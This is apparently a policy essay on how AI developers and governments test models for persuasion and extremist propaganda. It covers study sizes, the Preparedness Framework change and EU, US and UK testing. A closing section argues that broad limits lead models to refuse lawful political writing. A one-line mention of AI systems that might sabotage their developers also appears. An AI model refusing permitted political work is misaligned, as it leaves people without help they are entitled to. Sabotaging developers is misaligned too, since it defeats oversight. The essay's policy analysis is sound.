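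The results differed between subjects and countries, so a developer could not safely apply one study's results everywhere. But the three groups in each study averaged only about 370 people each. If changes of opinion had a standard deviation of 25 points, a study with groups of that size would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. Detecting a difference of 3.5 points would take 800 people per model in each study, or 14,400 people to compare two generations of models across all nine studies.

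A more practical plan would combine simple tests at every release with more demanding ones when something changes. At each release, the developer would run the side-by-side comparison described earlier on both the released model and a version that does not refuse. If it was publishing the weights, it would also test a fine-tuned copy. If the model's later training, tools or conversational style had changed substantially, it would run a new study with people. For a closed model, only the developer, or an institute given special access, can test the version that does not refuse.

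### From staged release to company frameworks

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, an early attempt to allow time for assessment during a launch. The company could watch what people did with a smaller model before releasing a larger one. This method works only if smaller models are a good guide to larger ones and misuse becomes visible within months. OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse, but some may have gone unnoticed, or people who might have misused the model may have found it too much trouble to use. Once the largest version was public, OpenAI could not act on anything it learned afterward.

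Developers of closed models can now withdraw or restrict a model after release, so their policies focus on which abilities call for extra safeguards. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a beta version, tracked four categories of risk: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI had said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). In principle, then, a model's persuasiveness alone could have blocked its release.

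In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories tracked under its Preparedness Framework. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". The tracked categories became biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a restriction on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

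The announcement does not explain which criteria persuasion fails. Persuasion is a plausible risk, and researchers can measure it in ordinary politics. The last criterion seems the hardest to meet, because propaganda usually works slowly and others have time to answer it. Leaflets may not pose a "net new" risk either, though thousands of simultaneous personal conversations more plausibly do. Fortune reports that some experts praised the revised framework's clearer categories, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, raised concerns about the framework.

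Google drew a different conclusion from similar considerations. Its framework includes a danger level for "harmful manipulation", which a model reaches if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google agrees that such harm develops relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, but it still includes the risk and uses these points to justify less costly security measures. Google calls the level exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

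Google's definition would still miss most extremist writing. It covers changes that happen "over the course of interactions with the model", such as when a chatbot talks a stallholder into hating the newcomers. A leaflet that the old families generate and hand out themselves is not clearly covered, because its readers never interact with the model.

Of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy, two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage their developers or users, and one concerns automated research. Anthropic addresses other misuse through its usage policy and its research on the effects of AI on society.

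| Developer | Persuasion or manipulation in the risk framework | Extremism | When it reassesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Removed in April 2025 | A category in its tests of forbidden content | Findings published with each frontier model |
| Anthropic | No threshold | A scenario in adversarial testing | Reports every three to six months, sooner for a much more capable model |
| Google | Exploratory danger level | Tested separately from manipulation | When a gain in capability could undermine the earlier assessment |

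### Testing by governments

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring developers to assess manipulation. The safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their legal duties. According to CSET, these developers must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public safety and fundamental rights.

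Following the code is voluntary, but developers must meet the underlying legal duties, which the European Commission gained powers to enforce on 2 August 2026. A developer could reasonably treat mass-produced extremist propaganda as manipulation or as a further risk to fundamental rights. But the code does not name terrorism as a category, so a developer could also assess manipulation on finance and health topics, as Google did, and never study propaganda.

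American and British testing has concentrated on dangers other than extremism. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary review of models before release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with leading developers that cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The UK AI Security Institute includes criminal misuse in its adversarial testing but, as Heath notes, does not name terrorism or violent extremism. A proposed US law would require annual reports to Congress for six years on terrorists' use of generative AI, but it would not require developers to test anything.

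### Do terrorism and extremism fall between the categories?

None of the three leading AI companies' risk frameworks treats terrorism and violent extremism as a separate area, although OpenAI's mentions terrorists as possible users of weapons-related abilities. *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), an opinion article in Breaking Defense, argues that the US government and AI companies concentrate on catastrophes such as engineered plagues and risk missing the more likely ways AI could help terrorists.

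The claim is right about the frameworks but too strong for testing as a whole. Heath acknowledges that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has a category for extremism and that Anthropic used extremism as a scenario when testing Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Neither company defines extremism in those documents. Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash has no similar language, but King states that Google tests its safeguards on terrorism separately from its research on manipulation. Heath also has a professional interest in more testing, as a consultant who tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic and as the head of a start-up that works on turning test results into policy.

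Most of the extremism tests in system cards measure how willing a model is to produce extremist content. For propaganda, the main gap is that developers do not seem to regularly publish measurements of how good a model's extremist writing would be without refusals, or how much that would add to what open-weight models already provide.

Heath recommends regular adversarial tests with outside specialists, a system for sharing intelligence on how terrorists misuse models, and permanent staff at government institutes to work on the subject. These measures seem more useful against propaganda than a new threshold that could stop a release. Such a threshold would have to specify the level at which harm becomes unacceptable, and nobody has measured how much extremist content of a given quality contributes to violence. A single category for "terrorism" would also need separate tests for propaganda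 and for help with attacks, because otherwise a good score on one could hide a bad score on the other.

### The cost to lawful politics

Stricter limits on persuasive writing would also affect people who are not extremists. The leaflet against the newcomers could be part of a lawful petition. A reply from the newcomers, asking for the right to keep their stalls, would use many of the same words and might appeal just as strongly to fear or loyalty. A model trained to avoid heated writing about the dispute could refuse to write either one.

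Broad limits avoid taking sides but block more lawful speech. OpenAI's restriction on political campaigning applies to moderate and extreme campaigns alike. It may reduce mass-produced propaganda from people who use OpenAI's models, but it could hurt a residents' group that has only a chatbot more than a large party that can pay writers. By Musser's figures, a propagandist who moves to a slightly worse open-weight model might pay 0.7 cents more per post, while a small campaign that goes back to writing by hand might pay 27 cents more or spend its own time.

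Rules against manipulation offer a narrower alternative. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which uses evidence and leaves people free to weigh it. A developer could forbid deception, fake identities and the exploitation of someone's distress without deciding which political views are acceptable. These rules would protect the stallholder in a private conversation. They would do less about a leaflet whose writers give their names, argue sincerely and cite true facts, but conclude that the newcomers must never vote. To stop a model from writing that leaflet, a developer has to object to the conclusion itself. It should then publish its definition of extremism and let outsiders check how evenly the definition is applied.
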